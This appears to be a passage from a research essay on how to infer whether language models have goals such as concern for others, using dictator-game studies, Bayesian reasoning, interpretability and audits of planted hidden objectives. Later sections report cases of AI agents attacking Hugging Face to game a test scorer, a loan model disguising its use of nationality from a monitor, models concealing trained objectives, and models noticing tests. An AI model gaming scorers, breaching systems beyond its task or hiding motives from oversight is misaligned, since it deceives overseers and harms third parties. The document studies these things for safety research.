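The first term is the share that the model keeps. The second applies when the model keeps more than half. The gap between the two shares is then 1 − 2p, and α is the weight on this "greedy" inequality. The third applies when the other player gets more than half, and β is the weight on that inequality.

Suppose the model offers less than half the pot. Offering one percentage point more would lose it one point of the pot but shrink the gap by two points, which is worth 2α. Raising the offer is worthwhile only if 2α is more than 1, which means α is more than 0.5. The table shows the value of four offers on either side of that threshold, with β set to 0.5.

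| Share offered | Value if α = 0.4 | Value if α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The best offer jumps from nothing to half as α passes 0.5, and no value of α makes 25% the single best offer. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, note that formulas of this kind predict extreme choices where people usually choose something in between. Cook and colleagues allow for intermediate offers by adding noise, so that the probability of an offer is proportional to exp(v(p)/λ). A larger λ makes the choice more random.

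A tiny change in the weight can therefore cause a large change in offers. Models with α = 0.49 and α = 0.51 are almost identical according to the formula, but without noise one keeps everything and the other gives away half.

### Comparing models with people

Cook and colleagues conclude that nearly all the models dislike inequality more than people do. They report the weights as natural logarithms, so a negative entry means that the weight is below 1, not that the model likes inequality. The table converts some of their estimates back into ordinary numbers and adds the matching human average from Nunnari and Pozzi.

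| Player | Logarithm of the weight on greedy inequality | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1.303 | 3.68 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.95 | 2.59 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.423 | 1.53 |
| Phi 4 | 0.394 | 1.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.755 | 0.17 |
| People, on average | −1.23 | 0.29 |

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who introduced the formula in 1999, used α for the dislike of having less than the other player (often called envy) and β for the dislike of having more (often called guilt). Cook and colleagues use the letters the other way round. For people, they give the logarithm of α as −0.86, a weight of about 0.42. That is Nunnari and Pozzi's average for envy, but because Cook and colleagues use α for guilt, the correct comparison is with the average for guilt, which is 0.29. Their other figure for people, −0.71 or about 0.49, matches neither of these averages, nor those in the later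 version, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022), which are 0.47 for envy and 0.33 for guilt.

Correcting the comparison widens the gap between people and most of the models. However, the size of the gap is not trustworthy, because offers alone cannot determine α, β and λ separately. As the formula stands, the probabilities depend only on two combinations of them:

(2α − 1)/λ and (1 + 2β)/λ

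Setting α = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.25 gives 4 and 12, as does setting α = 1.5, β = 2.5 and λ = 0.5. Both therefore predict the same offers with the same frequencies, although the second represents a much stronger dislike of inequality. Offers can show that α is above 0.5, but not that it is five or ten times the human average. The offers themselves are better evidence that models are more generous than people in this game. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen all gave more than the human players did.

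Words like "guilt" can also suggest a motive that the data don't support. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the formula to ultimatum games and found more guilt and less envy in language models than in people. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) did the same for Google's Gemma, estimated its guilt weight at about 0.54, and described it as biased toward guilt. But in the ultimatum game, the risk of refusal gives even a selfish player a reason to be generous. When Cook and colleagues tested Gemma 3 in the dictator game, which has no such risk, it offered nothing. If the two versions of Gemma behave alike, the generosity attributed to guilt may instead reflect caution about being refused.

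Cook and colleagues also included a "pie game" for comparison, in which the second player chooses which of the two shares to take. A selfish divider should split the pot evenly, to avoid being left with the smaller share. Gemma 3 offered about half in the pie game and nothing in the dictator game, so its offers depend on the payoffs. OLMo 2 offered about half in both, even though the dictator game gives no selfish reason to split evenly. This counts against self-interest as the explanation for OLMo 2's offers, but doesn't distinguish between concern for the other player, fairness and a learned rule.

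### Changing the role and the story

Llama 4 Scout gave about 45% as a player but recommended giving only about 1% as an adviser. Only the adviser's prompt contained the reminder that "Player A's objective is to get the highest possible number of points". Scout may have recommended so little because it was following this instruction, so the gap does not necessarily show that it is generous with its own money and selfish on behalf of others.

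A better design would test both roles with the reminder and both without it. As advisers, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 puzzlingly recommended giving slightly more than half despite the reminder, which is poor advice for someone who wants as many points as possible. It looks more like a fixed response to sharing problems, or confusion with the ultimatum game, than a considered attempt to help Player A.

Cook and colleagues also tried "masking" the game by keeping its payoffs but changing the story. In one version, someone back from Japan can sell leftover yen to a friend at a discount or exchange it at full value. In another, a landlord can reduce a tenant's rent, and in a third, a currency trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount. Offers generally fell as the stories became more anonymous and less like dividing a pot. OLMo 2 offered about 22% in one version of the landlord story and 6% in the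 other, while Phi 4 offered about 16% and 6%. Both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero in the yen and trading stories. Gemma 3's offers rose in the landlord stories, from nothing to about 12% or 13%.

These results show that "prefers equal splits" is too broad a description of OLMo 2 and Phi 4. They don't show that a learned rule produced the original offers, because the stories changed more than just the wording. Someone who cares about a stranger's welfare has little reason to give a discount to a financial institution, and a norm of equal division may not apply to rent. In the masked prompts that Cook and colleagues print, the model also gives advice or a forecast instead of dividing its own money. When Scout was an adviser in the original game, it also recommended giving almost nothing, so masking may not have caused its zero.

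One comparison within the yen story comes closer to testing concern for the recipient. The buyer was the user's best friend in some prompts and an acquaintance in others, and this made no reliable difference to the recommendations of any of the five models tested. A model that cared more about people close to the user would probably recommend a bigger discount for the friend. But a friend isn't necessarily in greater need, so a model that cared equally about everyone would also treat the two alike.

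The models' explanations of their offers add little evidence about their goals. When Cook and colleagues gave models detailed personas, most models kept offering fairly even splits but changed their reasons to suit the character. Playing an accountant called Kathleen, Mistral Small 3.1 said that a 45% offer "aligns with my professional values". If a model's reason changes with the persona while its offer stays the same, the reason probably didn't produce the offer.

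### Four changes to the $100 offer

The original example can be turned into a better test by changing one thing at a time. There were four candidates for what lies behind the model's $50 offer: the recipient's welfare alongside the model's own, a commitment to equal division, a learned rule, and the user's approval. Each of these four changes puts pressure on a different candidate:

- **Reworded task.** The model fills in a payment form that sends part of $100 to its own account and the rest to the stranger's. The form never mentions sharing, dividing or fairness, but it makes clear who receives what.
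- **Needier recipient.** The stranger can't afford medicine this week.
- **Unobserved choice.** The user will never find out how the model divided the money.
- **Harmful equal split.** If the stranger receives more than $40, he loses a benefit worth $200.

| Candidate | Reworded task | Needier recipient | Unobserved choice | Harmful equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's welfare, alongside the model's own | $50 | More than $50 | $50 | About $40 |
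| Commitment to equal division | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Learned rule | No clear prediction | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Approval | $50, if the user would still approve | Whatever the user would approve of | No reason to offer $50 | Whatever the user would approve of |

For the first candidate, a greater weight on the stranger's money in the earlier formula can represent need. If the weight doubles, the model maximises 2 × ln(g) + ln(100 − g), where g is the number of dollars it gives. The best offer is then about $67. With the harmful split, the same model would give $40, the most it could give without triggering the loss.

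The commitment here is specifically to dividing the $100 equally. A model committed to meeting people's needs would respond to the medicine, and one committed to equal final outcomes would respond to the lost benefit. The experimenter has to decide in advance which principle the row represents, because otherwise they could change the prediction to fit any result.

Approval is the hardest candidate goal to test because its predictions depend on what the model believes about the user. The prompt can make those predictions definite by stating the user's preference. If the user says "I like to see everything split down the middle", a model seeking approval should choose $50 even when that harms the stranger, while a model concerned for the stranger should choose $40. A model might treat the remark as an instruction, though, so experimenters still need the unobserved choice.

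No single column separates all four candidates. An unobserved choice only separates approval from the other three. A needier recipient separates concern for welfare from a commitment to equal division, but doesn't separate that commitment from the learned rule, since both predict $50. As in the experiment with Elaine, only the pattern across the columns identifies a candidate.

### Updating on a result

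A real result will seldom match one row exactly, because models choose with some randomness and the experimenter may be wrong about what a goal predicts. The experimenter can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate goal according to how well it predicted the result. The updated probability is the goal's prior probability times the probability of the result if the model had that goal, divided by the sum of these products for all the candidates.

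Suppose the even split survives the rewording. The numbers in this table are purely illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

| Candidate | Prior probability | Chance that the even split survives | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's welfare | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.28 |
| Commitment to equal division | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.44 |
| Learned rule | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.06 |
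| Approval | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.22 |

The chance is highest for the commitment because half of $100 is the same amount however the task is worded. It is lower for the recipient's welfare because a payment form might change how much the model thinks the stranger needs the money. It is lower still for approval because the user may not care how somebody fills in a form. The chance is only 0.1 for the learned rule because the form no longer resembles a sharing problem.

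The result makes a simple rule unlikely, but no candidate has a probability as high as 0.5. If the even split had disappeared, the same assumptions would have given probabilities of 0.23, 0.09, 0.41 and 0.27, in the order of the table. A simple rule would then have been the most likely candidate, at 0.41, though still less likely than not.

A second result can move the probabilities further. Suppose the model also gives a needier stranger exactly $50, and the probability of this result is 0.1 under welfare, 0.8 under the commitment, 0.9 under the rule and 0.3 under approval. Starting from the updated probabilities, the commitment rises to 0.71 and welfare falls to 0.06. The rule rises slightly to 0.10, because this result was very likely under it.

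This calculation assumes the two results are independent given the goal. That may be reasonable for results from a new wording and a needier recipient, but not for a hundred runs of the same prompt. Those runs would mostly measure how consistently the model gives one answer, and multiplying all of them into the calculation would produce false certainty.

The answer also depends on the chances used in the calculation. If the learned rule covers payment forms as well as obvious sharing problems, the chance that the even split survives might be 0.4 instead of 0.1. The rule's updated probability would then be 0.19. Experimenters who disagree about such a number should say so before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to choose the number that favours their own explanation.

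### Losing sight of the recipient

Rewording can hide that anyone is affected. If a model treats the second account on the form as a technical field, a change in its offer doesn't show whether it cares about strangers. The currency trading story has this problem, since the "institutional buyer" is barely a person.

Langosco and colleagues raise the similar possibility that a CoinRun agent trained to pursue the coin in one place might not recognise it in another. They could examine the critic's values and agents trained with more varied coin positions. Those agents learned to find the coin, which shows that the image contained enough information to locate it, but not that the original agents could recognise it.

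Because a language model can answer questions, the experimenter can test each wording of the task by asking the model, in a separate conversation, who gains or loses under each possible division and by how much. Wordings that lead to wrong answers are discarded. The questions should not come just before the choice, because they might remind the model to consider the stranger. A model that answers correctly may still not take the stranger into account when it chooses. The experimenter can partly check this by varying the payoffs, as in the pie game, and seeing whether the offers change.

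### Recognising the textbook game

The dictator game appears in much published research. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) used games from a well-known 2002 experiment, which it describes as "almost certainly" part of the models' training data. Cook and colleagues' models drew on such research while playing, and the researchers suspect that masking works partly by steering models away from that research.

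A model that recognises the game could still draw on either the theoretical prediction, which is to give nothing, or the experimental finding that people often share. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Llama-3-70B looked more selfish than GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek, which leaned towards the larger combined payoff. All four had probably been trained on much the same literature. Other influences can therefore still affect a model's answer, but its familiarity with the game makes any single answer hard to interpret.

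To control for recall, researchers can invent a task with unfamiliar details but the same consequences for the same recipient. After the model chooses, they can show it the task in a separate conversation and ask whether it resembles a known experiment. If the even split appears only in versions that the model recognises, recall becomes a much better explanation.

Cook and colleagues discuss a proposal by George Gui and Olivier Toubia to be more open with the model instead, by telling it how the conditions of the experiment differ, because hiding this can make its behaviour inconsistent. That might help when the aim is to simulate human subjects. The drawback for finding out a model's goals is that the model then knows it is in an experiment.

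### Suspecting a test

A model that wants approval has a good reason to behave well whenever it thinks someone may be testing it. This especially weakens the unobserved choice test, because even if the model is told that nobody will see the division, it can infer that somebody wrote the prompt and will read the reply.

The evidence that models can notice tests is fairly strong. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment and often understood their precise purpose. During a task about finding information, Claude 3 Opus had also remarked, unprompted, that someone might be testing it.

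*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on the internal activity of six models to tell evaluation prompts from prompts in ordinary use. At the best layer of each model, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random evaluation prompt than to a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5, so all six models carried some information about the difference. But the probes might be detecting features such as the tidy format of test questions, and their scores don't show whether suspicion of a test changes an offer.

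There is some evidence that an AI system could behave differently when it appears to be observed. Cook and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when the context implied that someone was judging its answers. The study used a personality questionnaire rather than a division of money, but the same kind of change would undermine an experiment that relies on the system choosing as if unobserved.

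Several controls reduce this problem, but none removes it. An experimenter can embed the division in a long, realistic piece of work, where filling in a payment form is one of fifty steps. She can also estimate how strongly the model suspects a test in each version, using a probe or questions in a separate conversation, and check whether the offers rise with suspicion. If they don't, suspicion is less likely to explain the even splits.

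She could also borrow Batson's precaution of including a group that should take the easier way out, in this case a copy of the model deliberately trained to seek approval. If the copy stops offering $50 when the prompt promises secrecy, the promise evidently works on at least one approval-seeker. If it still offers $50, the unobserved condition isn't working, and she can conclude very little from an even split by the original model. Even if the promise works on the copy, the result would not be conclusive, because the copy might be easier to fool than the original.

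### A rule that covers every condition

Suppose a model passes every test for concern about the recipient. It gives $50 on the payment form, $67 to the stranger who needs medicine, $50 when nobody is watching, and $40 when giving more would do harm. A sceptic can still propose a longer rule: give half, add a third if the other person is poor, and never give so much that they would lose money. This rule fits every result, and some rule can be found to fit any finite set of results.

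The best available control is to keep testing the model in situations that nobody had in mind when proposing the rule. For example, a debt collector might be about to seize any cash the stranger receives, but the model could pay the pharmacy directly. An agent that wants the stranger to have the medicine should then pay the pharmacy, which the sceptic's rule, as it stands, does not cover. Retrying a failed payment, as in the experiments on effort, is useful evidence for the same reason, especially if the model looks for a different way to pay.

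Langosco and colleagues tried to formalise the distinction between goals and rules. They compared how probable a path through a small grid would be if it came from an *agent* pursuing some goal square or from a *device*, a fixed policy with no goal. The method gave a probability of at least 99.99% that a program was an agent if it kept going to its target's former square from wherever it started, but about 7% if it had only memorised one route and got stuck after being moved.

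The method worked because the researchers could list every possible goal, each of which was a square on a small grid. They acknowledge that it is generally hard to say in advance how probable different goals are, and that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments. A language model could have goals about strangers, users, norms or its own training, and nobody has a complete list. A sufficiently flexible rule would also score well as an "agent", since the score depends only on the path. If a rule made the model find new ways to promote the stranger's welfare in every situation, even after the old ways had failed, it would be hard to say how following that rule differed in behaviour from having the goal.

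## Using evidence other than choices

If a far-reaching rule and an ultimate goal produce the same choices, other kinds of evidence can distinguish them only if they differ in some further way. Philosophers disagree about whether they do.

### What having a goal amounts to

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the *intentional stance*, in which we predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Interpretivism* builds on this idea, holding that a system has a goal if attributing that goal is the best way to predict its behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt a practical version, in which a system has a mental state to the extent that attributing it helps predict the system's behaviour.

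For an interpretivist, attributing a goal to a system also means predicting what it would do in situations nobody has tried, so an interpretivist needn't think that a table of dictator-game offers reveals a goal. Only a complete profile, covering the whole policy, would leave nothing out. If two attributions make the same predictions everywhere, there may be nothing more to know. In the form-filling task, for example, the reward for sending money and the reward for completing the form led to the same behaviour, and an interpretivist can say that there is no fact about which of them the model was pursuing.

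On the opposing view, a goal is an internal state that causes behaviour. Two models could then make identical choices while only one wanted the stranger to be better off. Some philosophers add that an agent must explicitly represent what it wants, for example in an inner language.

The two views differ on a program that Smith and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Ned Block. The program only looks up the right reply in an enormous table. If the replies came from a helpful model, attributing helpfulness to the table would predict its output very well. This gives an interpretivist some reason to say that the table wants to help, whereas on the causal view it wants nothing.

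The causal view seems right about the table, but requiring an explicit representation of every goal is too strict. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another, although nothing inside it represents that tactic. Its search produces the moves. An opponent who noticed the pattern could still use it to predict the program's play.

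In practice, both sides have reasons to look beyond choices. Those who hold the causal view want to find the cause of the choices, and interpretivists want to predict behaviour in untested situations. A model's reasoning, training and internal activity may help with either.

### Whether goals can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behaviour nor internal states can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. Under the behavioural measure they mainly criticise, a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it is optimising for that goal. The standard example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze.

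Such measures can fail when the mouse's choices make no difference. If every route ends in the same black hole, a mouse that wants to get there behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. A more serious problem is deciding how finely to describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. Adding a second mouse makes the calculation much harder, because each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do.

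Looking inside the mouse raises other problems, because different internal arrangements could produce the same cheese-seeking behaviour. A mouse might also find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese at all. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research that found brain activity in mice tracking progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal.

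Rajcic and Søgaard tested the internal approach by training up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained probes to identify each network's task from its raw weights, the numbers that determine its output. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not directly encode goals.

The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A network's weights determine everything it does, so unless both tasks have the same solution, the weights must contain the information. A researcher could probably recover it by giving each network examples from both tasks and seeing which ones it classified correctly.

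A probe can miss information that is present in a network's weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both turn an input x into 6x, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) both turn it into −6x. No linear probe on the two weights can separate the first pair from the second, but multiplying the weights does. Rajcic and Søgaard also tried non-linear probes, which could learn to multiply in a case this small, but larger networks with several layers have far more equivalent arrangements of weights. They accept that the type of probe could have caused the failure.

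Rajcic and Søgaard's conceptual argument is better, but it shows only that goals have no uniquely correct description. They say that a measurement reveals how a system relates to the framework used to describe it, but that relation can still be a matter of fact. Once researchers had stated the hypotheses "reach the coin" and "go right", moving the coin showed that the second predicted the agents' behaviour better, and this result did not depend on who observed them. Researchers can often test finer descriptions in the same way, for example by replacing the cheese with bread. They will eventually reach distinctions that no experiment can settle, but by then they may know enough for most purposes. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

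### Commitment that lasts

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) approach AI systems from political philosophy. John Rawls counted someone as a person for the purposes of justice if they had the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. They don't think current systems have these capacities. To count as a person, a system would need them in a robust and stable form and would have to exercise them over time. A copy of a model that ran for only a few minutes could perhaps have feelings, but whether it was a person would be much less clear.

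If robustness matters in this way, it is worth testing whether a commitment survives adverse circumstances. A model that protects a stranger's interests might stop when the user objects, when the work becomes tedious, or when another option earns a higher score. Models are easier to test this way than people because an experimenter can start identical copies from the same point and put each one under slightly more pressure than the last. A person would remember the earlier trials, and it would be wrong to put someone through a hundred real hardships.

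These tests have two weaknesses. First, a learned rule can be as persistent as a commitment. Second, hardship in a prompt is often only described, as when a model "gives up" $1,000 in a story and loses nothing.

### When stated reasons track the cause

A model can write out its reasoning before it acts, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, or it can explain its choice afterwards. Later explanations are weak evidence because a model can invent them to fit the character it is playing, as some did in the sharing games.

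Visible reasoning is better evidence when the model can't do the task without it. Smith and colleagues say that current models struggle to deceive in complex ways without writing out a plan, and that they reliably state their deceptive intent when they do. The text is then part of how the model arrives at the action, like the working for a sum too long to do in one's head. A $50 offer doesn't require written reasoning, so any reasoning written before it may not have influenced it.

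Training can also make a model's visible reasoning less reliable. If developers penalise the model for writing down a bad motive, it may learn to leave out the motive without changing its behaviour. Researchers can check whether the reasoning matters by editing it and letting the model continue. If the offer stays at $50 after they replace "the stranger needs this" with "the user will like this", neither reason seems to have affected the amount.

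METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used AI agents' visible reasoning to judge their motives in a real incident. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to be looking for information about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. The Decoder had reported, citing OpenAI, that they broke in to steal solutions to the test.

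Part of the evidence came from the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. Another AI model read the transcripts and tagged every motive it found, so one agent could have several.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
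| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The figures in the first two rows are too close to settle the question. When the same model picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. But METR thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and its investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which assigned the tags, was also one of the two models behind the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

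The agents' situation is better evidence. To pass, an agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that served as proof of success. Within hours of finding a way to communicate, the agents worked out how to generate the right flag for any of their tasks. They kept going because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in an unintended way. Like Suzie once she had her concert tickets, they already had what they were supposedly looking for, so a desire for the flags doesn't explain the attack.

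A legitimate solution would still have been useful, and some agents may have hoped to find one. But many were already very confident that their task was impossible. If they were right, there was no such solution to steal. METR's conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is less precise than the percentages make it seem.

The agents' reasoning seems fairly candid. They wrote openly about cheating and often noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. They also seemed to assume that the scorer would not look at their reasoning, and OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. However, METR had no access to the main model after the incident, so it couldn't run the obvious test to distinguish between competing explanations, which is to tell new agents that Hugging Face held solutions, tell them nothing about the scorer, and see whether they still attacked.

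Even if METR is right, learning about the scorer was only a means to passing the test. Passing might itself have been a means to something else. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could make their own run fail but would give the other agents useful information, and one of them weighed its options and concluded "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice".

This suggests its own score was not its only goal, but the sacrifice may have been small. The agents that recruited volunteers often looked for agents with little budget left, and some volunteers thought they had almost no chance of passing anyway. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. They may therefore have been following a learned rule, or treating requests from other agents as instructions. Investigating how training had produced the behaviour was outside METR's remit.

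### What training history rules out

If judges consistently gave greedy offers low scores, greed is unlikely to explain a model's behaviour. But the behavioral selection model shows that the scores cannot distinguish between remaining motives that always earn the same score.

Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that was trained by reinforcement learning to assess loan applications. It wrote a summary of each application, and a second copy of the model read the summary and made the decision. The researchers who built it had deliberately biased the data so that favouring applicants of certain nationalities earned more reward. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which avoided the penalty and still influenced the decision.

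Someone could know exactly what the training had rewarded and still not know why the model wrote this way. It might have been planning to conceal its use of nationality, or it might have acquired a reflex of describing some people more harshly. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but they say that finding out would take further investigation.

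They suggest a test for a similar case, in which a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. A researcher could similarly tell the loan model that the second copy ignores critical language. If the model uses that language as part of a plan to pass on information, it should look for another way to do so, but if the language is a reflex, the model should keep using it.

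Training records are also useful because they show which tests the model has already faced. In CoinRun, the coin's fixed position was more informative than the reward because it meant training had never separated the two goals. A developer who wants to understand the $50 offer could search the training data for cases where the user would have disliked an even split.

Suppose there were many such cases, and the judges always preferred the fair answer to the pleasing one. A model that wanted the user's approval would have scored badly, so that goal becomes less likely. But the model might still want the judges' approval, since a model with that goal would have scored perfectly. No record of rewards can rule out the goal of getting reward if the model can tell what earns it, because a model with that goal would give whatever answers the judges preferred.

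### Finding goals that researchers planted

Researchers can test methods for finding a model's goals on models they have trained to have a known goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the *reward model*, the system that rates replies during training, and to conceal this goal. Four teams that had not been told about the goal then investigated the model, and three found it. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), one of the methods the teams used was a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret.

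A game with four teams shows that an audit can work, but not how often it will. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All then had further training to stop them disclosing it. The investigator could chat with a model and, in most conditions, use an extra tool. It made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right.

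| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| An internal adjustment meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the models' text. Tools that used internal activity helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, they raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they slightly lowered it.

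Internal tools were sometimes very useful, though. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. The investigator discovered this in only one of 16 attempts by chatting, but in eight when it could see features from a sparse autoencoder. Some of these features related to regulation and AI governance, which gave it an idea of what to ask about. It succeeded even more often with two of the text-based tools, 15 times with each.

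None of these successes shows that the investigator found an ultimate goal. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one behaviour as secretly wanting users to become attached, and a guess counts as correct if it matches that description. But a model trained on conversations that build attachment may have learned a habit of steering people towards it without wanting anything. The researchers know what they trained the model to do, but they don't know for certain what it wants as a result.

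Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the different versions showed each quirk about equally often. Even so, a quirk was much easier to read from the internal activity of some versions than others. It was often harder to read when it had been mixed into the model's normal training, and generally much harder when the model had learned it by imitating another model's replies. Failing to find a goal inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

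Some newer tools describe internal activity in ordinary language, which makes their mistakes hard to notice. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested one such method. True accounts of a model's activity beat accounts of different activity in all 320 comparisons, but they beat fluent versions of the same account with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time. Training rewards the tool for distinguishing one piece of activity from another, which doesn't require every detail to be true. A description could therefore be clearly about the $50 offer and still be wrong that the model wants approval.

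Longer training may not solve this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether such tools could reveal that a hint had misled a model or that the model had made something up without saying so. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but longer training could make some results worse. They also found ways to reduce the number of false claims.

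### Changing what is inside

The probes that Mazeika and colleagues used did not show whether a model's internal activity influences its choices. To find that out, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the choices change.

Suppose researchers find one internal feature that tracks how much the stranger needs money and another that tracks whether the user will approve. In ordinary prompts the two rise and fall together, so both predict the offer. The researchers then turn down the need feature, leaving everything else alone, and the model still offers $50. When they turn down the approval feature, the offer drops to $10. So only the approval feature seems to influence the offer.

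Such changes can be misleading. The honesty adjustment in *AuditBench* often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. A large enough change to a model's activity may produce new behaviour without revealing what caused the old behaviour. It helps to try small changes in both directions and check that they don't affect unrelated answers.

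Even a clear result would not show that approval was the ultimate goal, because wanting something as a means also affects behaviour. If the model wanted approval only because it expected approval to raise its score, turning down the approval feature would have the same effect. But on the standard account, an instrumental desire depends on a belief about what the desired thing will lead to, so researchers could also try changing that belief.

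| Change inside the model | If approval is the ultimate goal | If approval is only a means to a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Turn down "the user will approve" | The offer falls | The offer falls |
| Turn down "approval raises the score" | The offer stays at $50 | The offer falls |

A drop in the second case would be good evidence that approval was a means, but the score might not be the ultimate goal either, since the model might pursue it as a means to something else. If the offer stayed at $50, approval might still be a means to something the researchers had not considered, or signs of approval might trigger a learned rule. The experiment also requires the model to represent the belief somewhere that researchers can find and change, and the chess program illustrates that it may not.

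### Beliefs and goals together

Smith and colleagues treat beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps us infer the third. We can usually make a reasonable guess about what an animal wants. For example, we can assume that a dog wants food, so we can infer something about its beliefs from what it does near an unattended plate. With language models, we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the desires.

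This affects every test of a model's goals. Suppose a model still gives a stranger $50 when the prompt says that an equal split will harm him. The model may care more about equality than about his welfare, or it may care about his welfare but not believe the prompt.

Asking the model what it believes only partly solves the problem. A model's beliefs can change with the prompt, and it may treat a description of a situation as a request to play a part. In an ordinary conversation, a model also does little other than talk, so if it contradicts itself, an observer can't use its actions to decide which statement it believes.

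Researchers can try to set a model's belief in advance by training it on many documents in which an invented fact is true. But Smith and colleagues warn that researchers would still have to check whether the model believes it. They cite earlier research which found that this training does not always work, especially when the invented fact is implausible.

They see more promise in studying agents that take real actions, although such cases also have more possible explanations. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face could already generate the right flags, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. This belief explains their behaviour, though it was false, because as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check. An observer who knew only that the agents could generate the flags might have concluded that they no longer cared about passing the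 test and wanted Hugging Face's data for some other reason.
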